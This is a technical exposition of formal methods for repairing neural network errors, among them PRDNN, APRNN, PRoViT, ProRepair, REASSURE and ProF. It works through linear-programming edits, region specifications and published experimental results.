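Hsu and colleagues list NNrepair among methods with formal guarantees, while Usman and colleagues, who developed it, say it provides none. Whether it does depends on what the guarantee covers. If last-layer constraints have a solution, the edited network classifies every input in those constraints correctly, apart from rounding errors. This applies to the network produced by that solver run, but not automatically to the classifier that NNrepair later assembles from the separate repairs for each class.

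Pattern constraints guarantee only that the inputs follow the pattern. This is enough in the small network because, when N2 is off and N3 is on, the class scores are 2 × N3 and 1.5 × N3, so class 0 wins for every input with that pattern. In a large network, NNrepair has no proof that the pattern determines the class, so even a failing input in the repair set could follow the pattern and still be misclassified. Running the edited network on the repair set reveals any such cases.

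Neither kind of guarantee extends to inputs outside the constraints. Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on other inputs that the models had classified correctly just before the solver's edits. After the edits, the models misclassified 7.3% and 8.6% of these on the first task, and 13.8% and 16.2% on the second, even though every passing input in the repair set kept its class. Without the passing inputs in the constraints, accuracy on the other inputs fell almost to zero.

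## Finding the smallest edit in an inner layer by linear programming

NNrepair's pattern constraints are easy to solve, but they can force a much larger edit than is needed to fix the error, and satisfying them doesn't guarantee that the network predicts the right class. Constraints on the class scores avoid both problems, but they are hard to solve in an inner layer because changing a weight there can also change which neurons are on.

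### Why the exact problem is hard

In the small network, changing the weight from N1 to N2 by δ gives class 0 a lead of −11δ on the failing input (1.5, 2) until N2 turns off at δ ≈ −0.318. The lead then stays at 3.5 however much further δ falls. The weight affects both the value that N2 passes on and whether N2 is on, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling. When a neuron turns on or off, the class scores change continuously, but the rate at which they respond to the weight jumps.

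The size of the smallest edit can also jump, as in Goldberger and colleagues' example with class scores of −2 and 2. The inputs are 3 and 4, and the sums entering the two hidden neurons are −5 and 2, so only the second neuron is on. The first class score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and the second class score is the reverse.

Suppose a repair may change the four weights into the hidden neurons, and the first score must be at least as high as the second. The smallest edit lowers both weights into the second neuron by 2/7 (about 0.286), which turns that neuron off and meets the requirement by making both scores 0. If the first score must be strictly higher, the first neuron has to turn on, which takes changes of more than 5/7 (about 0.714), over two and a half times as large.

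If an engineer knew which neurons would be on for each input after the repair, finding the smallest single-layer edit would be a linear program. The problem is hard because there are so many possible combinations of on/off states. Repair is NP-hard even if only one layer may change and every activation function is a ReLU. This means no known method solves every case in polynomial time, though particular repairs may still be easy.

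### The early exact method

Goldberger and colleagues solved the exact problem by turning it into a verification problem. In their example, they build a new network whose four inputs are the weight changes w1 to w4. Its first layer computes ReLU(3w1 + 4w3 − 5) and ReLU(3w2 + 4w4 + 2), and the rest of the original network follows. The verification tool searches for values of w1 to w4, each between −δ and δ, that make the first class score at least as high as the second. Repeating the search with different values of δ narrows the smallest one that works to about 0.286.

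Each example in the repair set adds another copy of the network to the problem. Verification is NP-complete, and its running time can grow exponentially with network size, so each added example can make the problem much slower to solve. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this approach repaired three points on the aircraft collision-avoidance network after a few days. Their own method, PRDNN, repaired the same network in 21 seconds, with constraints at more than 150,000 points.

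That comparison overstates the benefit of PRDNN's new idea. PRDNN edited the last layer in this experiment, where repair is a linear program even without that idea. Goldberger and colleagues' run also included a search for new counterexamples after each edit.

### Separating the two effects

Ma and colleagues explain that recent methods with guarantees rely on a ReLU network becoming linear once every neuron's on/off state is fixed. PRDNN fixes the states by converting the network into a decoupled network with two copies of the weights, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call the activation channel and the value channel.

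An input first goes through the activation channel, which works like the original network and determines which neurons are on. It then goes through the value channel, where each neuron passes on its weighted sum if its counterpart in the activation channel is on and outputs zero if it is off, regardless of the sum's sign. The two channels start with the same weights, so the decoupled network initially gives the same outputs as the original. The repair then changes only the value channel.

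In the small network, suppose the value channel's weight from N1 to N2 changes by δ = −0.4. N2 stays on for (1.5, 2) in the activation channel, so the value channel passes on −0.225 instead of zero. The class scores become 14.34 and 9.94, and class 0 leads by 4.4, which is −11 × −0.4. This linear relationship holds for every δ, whereas in the ordinary network the lead stops growing at 3.5.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove this in general. Choose one layer, and let Δ be the list of changes to its weights in the value channel. For any input x, the output is

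N(x; Δ) = N(x) + J(x)Δ,

where N(x) is the original output. J(x), the Jacobian, is a table with a row for each class score and a column for each weight in the layer. Each entry gives the rate at which that score changes with that weight. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that works for small changes. In a decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size.

In the value channel, the layers before the edited one don't change, so the edited layer receives fixed numbers and each of its sums is linear in Δ. The activation channel doesn't change either, so each neuron multiplies its sum by a 1 or 0 that doesn't depend on Δ. Each later layer takes weighted sums of these results, with unchanged weights, and again multiplies them by fixed 1s or 0s. These steps preserve linearity, so the output is linear in Δ. The proof fails if two layers change at once, because their unknowns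 would multiply each other.

The theorem also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. For these, the value channel replaces the curve with its tangent line at the sum that the activation channel computed.

### The algorithm and two worked examples

For each example in the repair set, PRDNN calculates the original class scores and the Jacobian for the chosen layer. It substitutes the formula above into the required inequalities, which makes them linear in Δ. A linear programming solver then finds the smallest Δ in the L1 or L∞ norm, and PRDNN adds it to the value channel's weights.

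In the small network, let a, b, c and d be the changes to the weights N0→N2, N1→N2, N0→N3 and N1→N3. The table gives the lead of the correct class for each of the five inputs.

| Input | N2 | N3 | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), failing | on | on | −10a − 11b + 1.25c + 1.375d |
| (1, 1) | off | on | 2 + 0.5c + 0.75d |
| (1, 0) | off | on | 0.75 + 0.25d |
| (0, 1) | on | on | 9 + 8a + 4b − c − 0.5d |
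| (−1, 1) | on | off | 21 + 12a + 2b |

If every lead must be at least 0.1, the smallest L1 edit is b = −0.0091, because b has the largest effect on the failing input per unit of change. No neuron changes state, so this edit would also work in the ordinary network. It also leaves (0.6, 1) in class 1, the correct class.

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's own example, the edit works only in the decoupled network. Their network has one input, x, and one output, y. For positive x it computes

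- h2 = ReLU(x)
- h3 = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = −h2 + h3

A third hidden neuron, h1, is off for these inputs. The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0.

Let Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to the weights from x to h2 and h3, and let Δ4 be the change to h3's bias. Only h2 is on at 0.5, while both neurons are on at 1.5, so the constraints are

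- −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ2 ≤ −0.8
- −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 ≤ 0

The first constraint requires Δ2 to be between 0.6 and 1. Setting it to 0.6 lowers the second output to −1.9, so Δ3 and Δ4 must raise that output by at least 1.7. Each unit of Δ3 raises it by 1.5 and each unit of Δ4 by only 1, so the smallest L1 edit sets Δ3 to 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133, and leaves Δ4 at 0. The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each just inside its permitted range.

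Copying this edit into the ordinary network would push the output outside the permitted range. At x = 0.5, the sum entering h3 would become 2.133 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.067, which would turn h3 on and raise the output to −0.733.

The linear program has one row for each inequality and one column for each weight in the layer, so the solver takes polynomial time. Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest network was a version of the image classifier SqueezeNet with nine classes and about 728,000 parameters. With 752 images in the repair set, repairing the layer that gave the lowest drawdown took eight and a half minutes. Calculating Jacobians took most of the time on this network. Repairing an inner layer of a digit classifier took 656 seconds, of which the solver used 624.

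### What "smallest" means

Among edits to the chosen layer of the decoupled network, PRDNN finds the smallest one, in the chosen norm, that satisfies the constraints. Changing more than one layer may allow a smaller edit. Refaeli and Katz give an example in which the smallest single-layer repair has an L1 size of 2.21, while a repair that changes two layers has a size of 2.11. To look for such repairs, their tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network at one or more layers, tries new values for the neurons there, and then solves a single-layer repair for each part. There are infinitely many values to try, so 3M-DNN runs until a time limit and returns the smallest edit it has found.

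A small weight change can still cause a large change in the network's behaviour. In Refaeli and Katz's two-layer repair, one of the changes is only 0.01, but it cuts a later neuron's output from 10 to 0 and one class score from 11 to 1.

The smallest edit also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the small network, multiplying both weights into N2 by 10 and dividing both weights out of it by 10 does not change the class scores for any input. But it does change the smallest L1 edit that gives class 0 a lead of 0.1 on the failing input. Before the rescaling, that edit decreases the weight from N1 to N2 by 0.0091. Afterward, it increases the weight from N1 to N3 by 0.073. The two edits also affect other inputs differently. For (1, 1), the original edit leaves both scores unchanged, while the new one raises both.

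PRDNN greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary signs in Ma and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, even though it minimised its edit there too. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that PRDNN had lower drawdown than fine-tuning because its edits were minimal. But their main fine-tuning baseline changed every layer, while PRDNN changed only one, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from minimising the edit.

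One improvement is to minimise the change in the network's outputs as well as the change in its weights. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) do this for the inputs in the repair set in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Minimising both discourages unnecessary changes to the scores of passing inputs in the set, but has no direct effect on inputs outside it.

### The cost of a second set of weights

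A decoupled network runs both channels for every input. Tao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for a batch of 10,000 digits, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original network. A simple implementation also doubles the storage, but the two channels differ in only one layer, so a better implementation can store the original network plus the new version of that layer. REASSURE, which attaches patches to the network, can increase size and running time far more. After a repair covering 500 points, a digit classifier grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

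Decoupling can also make the output jump, so that two almost identical inputs get very different scores. An ordinary ReLU network's output is continuous. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, the original output is −1 on both sides of x = 1, but after the repair it is about −1.6 just below that point and −0.47 just above it. The output jumps because the activation channel still turns h3 on at x = 1, where the sum entering h3 in the value channel is already 1.133.

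### Keeping the original architecture

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, edits the ordinary network and adds constraints that fix the neurons' states. For each example in the repair set, it runs a reference point, which can be the example itself, through the original network to see which neurons are on. It then requires the sum entering each neuron, from the edited layer onwards, to keep the sign it had for the reference point. These constraints are linear in the unknowns, and so are the class scores for edits that satisfy them.

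APRNN can also change the biases of the edited layer and all later layers, because a bias is added to a sum and no unknown weight multiplies it. The table compares L1-minimal edits for Sotoudeh and Thakur's example. The last two rows use APRNN's state constraints, which here keep h3 off at x = 0.5.

| Network and parameters edited | Smallest edit | L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled, first layer | Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.133 | 1.733 |
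| Ordinary, first layer | Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.2, Δ4 = −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary, first layer and output bias | Δ3 = 0.733, output bias −0.3 | 1.033 |

Fixing the states in the ordinary network makes the edit slightly larger, but letting the output bias change reduces it by more than that increase. All three edits give outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, and the last two do so without a jump at x = 1.

Fixed states can also make a repair impossible. Tao and colleagues give an example of a network with one input, whose output must be at most 0.4 when the input is 2.5, at least 0.5 when it is 3, and at most 0.5 when it is 3.5. The same neurons are on at all three points, so the output between them follows a straight line. The output at 3 is therefore the average of the other two, so it can be at most 0.45. PRDNN finds no solution, although an ordinary network with different weights can meet all three requirements.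 APRNN finds one if the engineer uses 1.5 as the reference point for 2.5. This turns one neuron off at 2.5 while it stays on at 3, so the slope of the output can change between them.

Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with their own implementation of PRDNN on digit classifiers, using 100 foggy images as the repair set. Both methods corrected all 100 images. The table gives the gain in accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits and the drawdown on ordinary digits, both in percentage points.

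| Layers × neurons per hidden layer | APRNN gain | APRNN drawdown | APRNN time | PRDNN gain | PRDNN drawdown | PRDNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 31.5 | 1.3 | 5 s | 23.3 | 2.1 | 187 s |
| 9 × 100 | 19.1 | 2.7 | 92 s | 9.2 | 9.6 | 11 s |
| 9 × 200 | 24.7 | 1.4 | 372 s | 6.6 | 3.9 | 15 s |

APRNN had a larger gain and lower drawdown than PRDNN on all three networks, but was slower on the two deeper ones. The 9 × 100 network gives the fairest comparison because only there did both methods edit the same layer. But APRNN could also change later biases, so its advantage may not come from keeping the original architecture. In Ma and colleagues' traffic-sign test, APRNN did slightly more damage than PRDNN.

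APRNN does worse with activation functions that are not piecewise linear. Hardswish, for example, is linear only for sums of at least 3 or at most −3, so the constraints must move every sum out of the range between them. On a 3 × 100 digit classifier with Hardswish, repairing 100 foggy images lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 25.3 points, compared with 1.3 points on the ReLU network of the same size. With GELU, an activation function common in Transformers, accuracy fell by 42.2 points. The solver succeeded within eight seconds in both cases, so its speed does not indicate whether a repair is good.

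Tao and colleagues also repaired two much larger image classifiers, ResNet152 (60.2 million parameters) and VGG19 (143.7 million). Each repair set contained 50 misclassified images, either foggy ones or unusual photographs. APRNN took 32 to 61 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 1.33 points. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

After the foggy-image repairs, accuracy on the same 50 photographs with lighter or heavier fog rose by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 points for VGG19. The test included no new photographs, so it doesn't show whether the repair helps with them. APRNN edited layers near the output of both classifiers, so the results don't show that it could edit an early layer of a network this large.

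### Repairing the last layer of a vision transformer

Neither method deals well with the inner layers of a vision transformer. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) returns to the last layer, where no states need to be held fixed. Its method, PRoViT, instead addresses the size of the linear program when there are many classes.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 1,000 classes, and its last layer takes 768 inputs. A standard repair of that layer has 769,000 unknowns, including the biases, and each image adds 999 inequalities. In Nawas and colleagues' experiment, the solver ran out of memory with more than 700 images.

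PRoViT changes only the weights and biases of the classes that appear in the repair set. Those 700 images came from 14 classes, which leaves 10,766 unknowns. For each image, the correct class must score higher than the 13 other classes in the repair set and the highest-scoring of the remaining 986, whose scores can't change. This reduces the inequalities per image from 999 to 14. The time to repair 700 images fell from 28,115 seconds to 261, with similar drawdown and gains on unseen images.

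PRoViT's published constraint is stricter than necessary. It requires the correct class's new score to exceed the highest score in the original network, even if the repair can lower that highest score. In the small network, lowering the weight from N3 to y1 would break the tie on (1.5, 2), but the constraint would rule out this repair because class 0's score would still be 12.6875.

Nawas and colleagues corrected networks' classifications of up to 10,000 images at once, with the images corrupted by fog, frost, snow or changes in brightness. Repairing a larger transformer, ViT-L/32, took 52 minutes. Accuracy on unseen corrupted photographs from the same 20 classes rose by 31.7 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.02 points. Fine-tuning the last layer for one round before solving the linear program increased the gain to 37.8 points and the loss on ordinary photographs to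 0.74 points.

The repair set was less varied than its size suggests. Nawas and colleagues made the 10,000 images from 100 photographs, five for each class, by applying four kinds of corruption at five strengths and rotating each result to five angles. But the unseen images came from different photographs, so the gain still shows that the repair generalises.

PRoViT's speed also depends on the repair set covering few classes. If the set includes every class, the method reduces to the standard linear program, although Nawas and colleagues report repairs for sets covering up to 40% of the 1,000 classes.

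Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers much better than older image classifiers. With 2,000 images from four classes, the linear program lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11.3 points for ResNet152 and 0.01 points for the vision transformer ViT-L/32. But VGG19, also an older classifier, lost only 1.0 point and gained 50.1 points on unseen corrupted photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell sharply only when the repair included fine-tuning. The researchers leave the reason for the difference between architectures to future work.

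### The largest repairs so far

The table gives the largest network that each method repaired in these experiments.

| Method | Network | Repair set | Layer edited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN (2021) | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million parameters | 752 images | One of ten, chosen for lowest drawdown | 8.5 minutes |
| APRNN (2023) | VGG19, 143.7 million parameters | 50 images | A fully connected layer near the output | 32 to 61 minutes |
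| PRoViT (2024) | ViT-L/32 | 10,000 images | Last | 52 minutes |

The solver's work depends mainly on the number of unknown weights, the number of examples and, for APRNN, the number of neurons whose states it must hold fixed, so a large network is not necessarily hard to repair. PRoViT can handle a large transformer because its linear program includes only the last layer.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from exact linear programs for inner layers. WARP uses approximate constraints, ProRepair uses gradient descent, and RepTran uses evolutionary search. Ishimoto and colleagues did, however, choose PRoViT as the solver-based method to compare with RepTran.

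## Requiring correct answers over whole regions of input

The repairs described so far correct a finite list of inputs, so an input that differs slightly from a listed one can still fail. In the small network, changing the weight from N1 to N2 by −0.0091 gives class 0 a lead of 0.1 on the failing input (1.5, 2). Suppose every input within 0.1 of this one in each coordinate also belongs in class 0. After the edit, class 1 still leads by 2.0 on one of these inputs, (1.4, 2.1).

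Adding more examples narrows such gaps but can't close them, because the square around (1.5, 2) contains infinitely many inputs. Similarly, an engineer may want a digit classifier to be correct for every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one, or for every small change to an image's pixels. A safety rule for an aircraft collision-avoidance network covers a range of positions and speeds.

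### Stating the requirement

A region specification pairs each region R with the class c that its inputs belong in. The repaired network must satisfy

y_c(x) − y_j(x) ≥ 0 for every x in R and every other class j,

where y_c and y_j are class scores. A listed example is a region containing a single point. Ma and colleagues use boxes, in which each input value has a lower and an upper limit. Sotoudeh and Thakur allow any bounded convex shape with flat sides, including a line. If I is a clear image and F is the same image in fog, the points I + t(F − I), with t between 0 and 1, form a line that covers every amount of fog between the two.

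The region must not include inputs that belong in another class. If the square around (1.5, 2) extended 0.2 in each direction instead of 0.1, it would contain (1.32, 2.2), which is 2.2 times (0.6, 1). A network without biases always gives these two inputs the same class. Since (0.6, 1) belongs in class 1, no edit to the weights could satisfy both requirements.

### Why checking the corners is enough

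A ReLU network divides its inputs into pieces. Within each piece, the same neurons are on for every input, so the class scores and the differences between them are linear functions of the input. A linear function on a flat-sided shape takes its lowest value at a corner. If the correct class has the highest score at every corner of a piece, it therefore has the highest score throughout the piece.

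All four neurons N0 to N3 are on throughout the smaller square, so the square lies within one piece. Class 0 leads there by 12x0 − 9x1. The table shows this lead at the four corners and how it changes when the weight from N1 to N2 changes by b.

| Corner | Lead of class 0 | Lead after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.9) | −0.3 | −0.3 − 10.4b |
| (1.4, 2.1) | −2.1 | −2.1 − 11.2b |
| (1.6, 1.9) | 2.1 | 2.1 − 10.8b |
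| (1.6, 2.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 − 11.6b |

A lead of at least 0.1 at every corner requires b to be about −0.196 or lower. This edit is more than 20 times as large as the one that corrects only the centre.

When a region spans several pieces, the method must check the corners of each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with their earlier one-input network, which outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at both x = 1 and x = 1.5. The repair must keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Reducing the weight into h2 by 0.133 is enough to bring both ends within the limits, but the output at x = 1, where h3 turns on, is still −0.87. Adding a constraint at x = 1 increases the reduction to 0.2, and the outputs at the three points become −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

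The edit could also move the boundaries between pieces, which would change the corners. PRDNN avoids this because its decoupled network uses the original weights to determine which neurons are on. The pieces stay the same, so repairing a region becomes a linear program with constraints at the corners. If the program has no solution, no edit to the layer being edited in the decoupled network can satisfy the specification.

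The number of corners can be large even for simple regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier along 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to its foggy version. The lines had 16,024 corners in total, counting each boundary between two pieces twice because the repaired network's output can jump there. With ten classes, this gives about 144,000 inequalities. Finding the corners took one second.

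The number of corners of a box doubles with each added dimension. A box in 16 dimensions has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, corners before the network divides it into pieces. If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit can vary, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners. The number of pieces also grows, roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the region's dimension. For a network with 300 neurons, this is 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion in five, ignoring constant factors.

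### PRDNN's aircraft repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran into the dimension limit when repairing an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The network takes five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses one of five advisories. It violated a safety property that covers a five-dimensional region, but for a network of this size the available tool could find the pieces in at most two dimensions, so they selected ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

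PRDNN repaired all ten slices in 21.2 seconds, including 7.0 seconds in the linear programming solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested 5,466 other points that the original network had classified correctly, and the repaired network got all of them right. They also tested 5,466 points outside the repair set where the original network had violated the safety property. The repair corrected 5,176 of these, but the network still violated the property at the other 290 (5.3%). The proof of correctness applies only to the slices, which are infinitely thin compared with the full region and so cover almost none of it.

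The proof for the slices themselves may also have a gap. The safety property allows either of two advisories, and a linear program can't express that "or". Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing, at each corner, whichever of the two the original network scored better. This is sound if all corners of a piece get the same choice, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose the highest score wins, and the three advisories score 10, 0 and 9 at one corner and 0, 10 and 9 at another. An allowed advisory wins at each corner, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 9, so the forbidden third advisory wins.

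### How ProRepair works

Ma and colleagues designed ProRepair to avoid listing corners. It edits the early layers, whose outputs are called features, and leaves the later layers unchanged. Like VeRe, it uses linear relaxation, in this case to calculate a lower bound on the correct class's lead over a whole region. If the bound is zero or more, the region is proved correct. Otherwise, ProRepair repeats these steps:

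1. **Find a counterexample.** The lower bound is a linear function of the input, so ProRepair can calculate directly which point in the region makes it lowest. It runs the network on that point to check whether the answer is really wrong.
2. **Find a target box.** ProRepair draws a small box around the counterexample's features and calculates a bound for the later layers over the box. If this doesn't prove that the whole box gives the right answer, ProRepair moves the centre to the most promising point in the box and tries again.
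3. **Edit the early layers.** Gradient descent moves the counterexample's features towards the centre of the target box until the network classifies the counterexample correctly.
4. **Verify.** ProRepair recalculates the bounds for every region and stops if it can prove them all.
5. **Split.** ProRepair cuts each unproved region in half. It cuts across the input with the highest product of its range and its estimated effect on the unproved requirements. Smaller regions give tighter bounds.

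Suppose ProRepair is repairing the small network over the square around (1.5, 2), with N0 and N1 as the early layer. The lowest bound is at (1.4, 2.1), where class 1 leads by 2.1, so this point is a real counterexample. Its features N0 and N1 are both 2.8. ProRepair centres a box on these features, extending 0.1 in each direction, and moves the centre to (2.7, 2.9), (2.6, 3.0) and then (2.5, 3.1). Class 0 leads by at least 1.05 throughout the final box.

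The edit should therefore lower N0 and raise N1. Suppose it lowers both weights into N0 by 0.04 and raises both weights into N1 by 0.04. The features become 2.66 and 2.94, and class 0 leads by 0.105. The features are still outside the box, but the network now classifies the counterexample correctly, so gradient descent can stop. Class 0 also leads by at least 0.105 everywhere else in the square, and the four passing inputs keep their classes.

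Unlike PRDNN, ProRepair doesn't look for the smallest edit, and a failed run doesn't prove that a repair is impossible. A run fails when gradient descent or the box search reaches its limit, or when splitting produces more than 10,000 regions.

### ProRepair's results on regions

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 aircraft networks that violated a safety property. The property requires "clear of conflict" to get the best score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and it covers a region with all five input dimensions. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks in an average of 4.4 seconds each, dividing the region into 22 to 445 parts. APRNN, the only method they compared it with, repaired 8, even though they had first divided the region into more than 500 parts by hand. ProRepair sometimes also used a slower, exact verifier because its bounds were too loose for some cases.

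This is strong evidence that ProRepair can satisfy a rule that APRNN usually can't. It doesn't show that the repaired networks still give good advice on other inputs, because a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would also satisfy the rule. The networks' training and test data are not public, and Ma and colleagues report no accuracy for them.

APRNN and ProRepair have both been tested on repairing image classifiers against small changes to pixels, with accuracy measured after repair. In each test, a chosen number of pixels in one misclassified image could vary within a fixed range. With up to about ten varying pixels on a digit classifier, both methods worked well, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell by at most 1.28 percentage points with APRNN and 0.41 with ProRepair. With 16 varying pixels, ProRepair took less than a second, while APRNN took over 12,000 seconds on average,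 failed in 2 of 20 tests, and lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

On a classifier of everyday objects, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 tests with 20 varying inputs, 48 with 100 and 41 with 160, and average accuracy barely changed. The number of varying inputs it could handle depended largely on the quality of the bounds. With the crudest of three methods of calculating them, it succeeded in 11 tests with 100 varying inputs and none with 160.

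ProRepair also succeeded in 49 of 50 tests in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, but each pixel could change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the difference between adjacent grey levels in an 8-bit image, so the region contains no other 8-bit image. These tests show that the method can handle many dimensions, but not that it can protect an image against realistic changes to all its pixels.

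### ProRepair's results on listed examples

The same method can repair listed examples without splitting regions. The table gives averages over the 15 test sets of corrupted digits, for a network with six layers of 100 neurons and a repair set of up to 100 failing images.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on unseen corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
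| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 99.8 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |

Ma and colleagues also repaired backdoors in 24 image classifiers, using 50 failing inputs for each. ProRepair corrected every repair set in at most 2.3 seconds. On average, ordinary accuracy fell by about two points, and the repaired networks classified about 73% of unseen marked images correctly, compared with about 35% for the best of the four other methods. As before, PRDNN and APRNN had no passing inputs.

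Because ProRepair doesn't hold neurons' on/off states constant, it can also repair networks with smooth activation functions. In a backdoored GELU network that classified everyday objects, the repair raised accuracy on unseen marked images from 13.2% to 74.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 89.0%.

### Adding a patch for each region

Another way to limit side effects is to leave the original weights alone and add a correction that applies only in the faulty region. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduces REASSURE, which takes this approach. For each faulty region, REASSURE finds the linear function that corrects the output throughout the region while keeping the largest change as small as possible. It then adds a small network that switches this function on inside the region and fades it out just beyond the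 edge.

In Fu and Li's example, the output must stay between 0 and 2 when x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1. In the faulty piece, the output is 3x1 + x2 − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). Their published patch, −0.5x1 − 0.5x2, lowers that output to 2. But it also lowers the output at another corner, (0.2, 0.4), from 0 to −0.3, below the permitted range. The patch (3 − 5x1 − 5x2)/7 keeps the output within the range at all four corners.

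REASSURE can find the patch without listing corners. For each inequality, it replaces the search for the worst point in the piece with its dual, an equivalent linear program whose unknowns are multipliers on the piece's boundaries. This turns the whole repair into one linear program.

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with PRDNN on 87 faulty pieces of a simplified aircraft network with three inputs. Both repaired every piece. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN took 26 seconds, most of it spent listing corners, and reduced accuracy to 85.6%. REASSURE added about 66 parameters per piece, or roughly 5,700 in total, to a network that had about 3,000.

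In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose PatchPro, which adds one patch for each image's neighbourhood, meaning all the images within a set distance of it. If a separate check finds that an input lies in the neighbourhood, PatchPro adds the patch's output to the original class scores. It trains each patch by gradient descent to reduce an upper bound on the wrong classes' lead over the correct class. A bound that rules out a win by any wrong class proves that the repaired network classifies the whole neighbourhood correctly. Like ProRepair, PatchPro splits regions it can't prove correct.

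Chi and colleagues used PatchPro to repair a small digit classifier for 1,000 neighbourhoods in which every pixel could change by up to 0.1. The repair took 768 seconds and did not reduce accuracy. In the same comparison, PRDNN reduced accuracy by 42.4 points, and REASSURE ran out of time or memory.

The guarantee alone is not very impressive, because a program could meet it by recognising each neighbourhood and returning the correct label. The patches are more useful if they also help on inputs outside every neighbourhood. For these inputs, PatchPro applies the patches made for the class that the original network predicts, without proof that they will help. If that prediction is wrong, PatchPro may choose the wrong patches. On large networks, PatchPro estimates the range of features from sampled attacks, so it gives no guarantee even inside the neighbourhoods.

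### Requiring the same answer for similar people

Fairness can also be a requirement over a region of inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* introduces ProF, which requires the network to give the same answer for all inputs that match a given person except in protected attributes such as age or gender. ProF first trains the early layers to produce similar features for these inputs. It then edits the last layer by mixed-integer programming, where an integer variable selects which of the two possible answers the group gets.

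As in ProRepair, loose bounds force larger edits. In the paper's example, the answer depends on whether 1 − 0.1h1 − 0.1h2 is negative, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + 6x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − 6x2). The protected attribute x1 ranges from 0 to 8, and x2 ranges from −1 to 1. h1 and h2 can each reach 14, but not for the same input, and their sum never exceeds 16.

If the constraints allow h1 and h2 to both be 14, the two weights must change by a total of 0.129 to keep the answer non-negative. ProF's bounds track how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs, which reduces the total to 0.098. Exact bounds would reduce it to 0.075.

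On four datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 95.9%, compared with 71.4% for the best existing method. Its guarantee covers only the people in the repair set and others who differ from them in the permitted ways. Because the guarantee requires answers to be consistent but not necessarily correct, ProF includes some training data in its first step to help preserve accuracy.

### Outside the stated regions

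A region guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but none outside the region. In the small network, the edit of −0.196 puts the whole square around (1.5, 2) in class 0, but (1.3, 2.1), just outside the square, remains in class 1. Similarly, making a network robust to small changes in one image guarantees nothing about other images, even those of the same digit.

The guarantee also does not protect correct answers outside the specified regions. REASSURE limits the damage by confining each patch to a faulty piece and its immediate surroundings. Methods that edit shared weights, such as PRDNN and ProRepair, can change the answer for any input. An engineer can add regions around important inputs that the network already classifies correctly, but each one makes the repair harder, and together they cover only a small part of the inputs the network may encounter.

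## What to do when no solution exists or the solver is too slow

An exact solver may find an edit, prove that no edit meets the constraints, or run out of time. If it proves that no edit exists, the engineer has to change the examples, the set of weights to edit, or the method. If it runs out of time, a repair may still exist, and a smaller problem or a longer run may be enough to settle the question.

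### How constraints come into conflict

One extra example can make a repair of the small network impossible. After the inner-layer edit, which changed the weight from N1 to N2 from −1.5 to −1.9, the network assigns the input (1, 0.9) to class 0. Suppose its correct label is class 1. For this input, N0 is 0.8 and N1 is 1.4, so N2 is 0 and N3 is 3.8. The passing inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), which belong in class 0, also have an N2 of 0, and their N3 values are 1.5 and 4 respectively.

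If only the weight from N3 to y1 may change, the conflict is easy to see. The passing inputs need an increase of less than 0.5, and the new input needs one of more than 0.5. Freeing every last-layer weight and adding biases doesn't help. With N2 at 0, class 1 leads by

q × N3 + r,

where q is the difference between the two classes' weights from N3, and r is the difference between their biases. The repair needs this lead to be negative when N3 is 1.5, positive at 3.8 and negative again at 4. The graph of the lead is a straight line, so it can cross zero only once.

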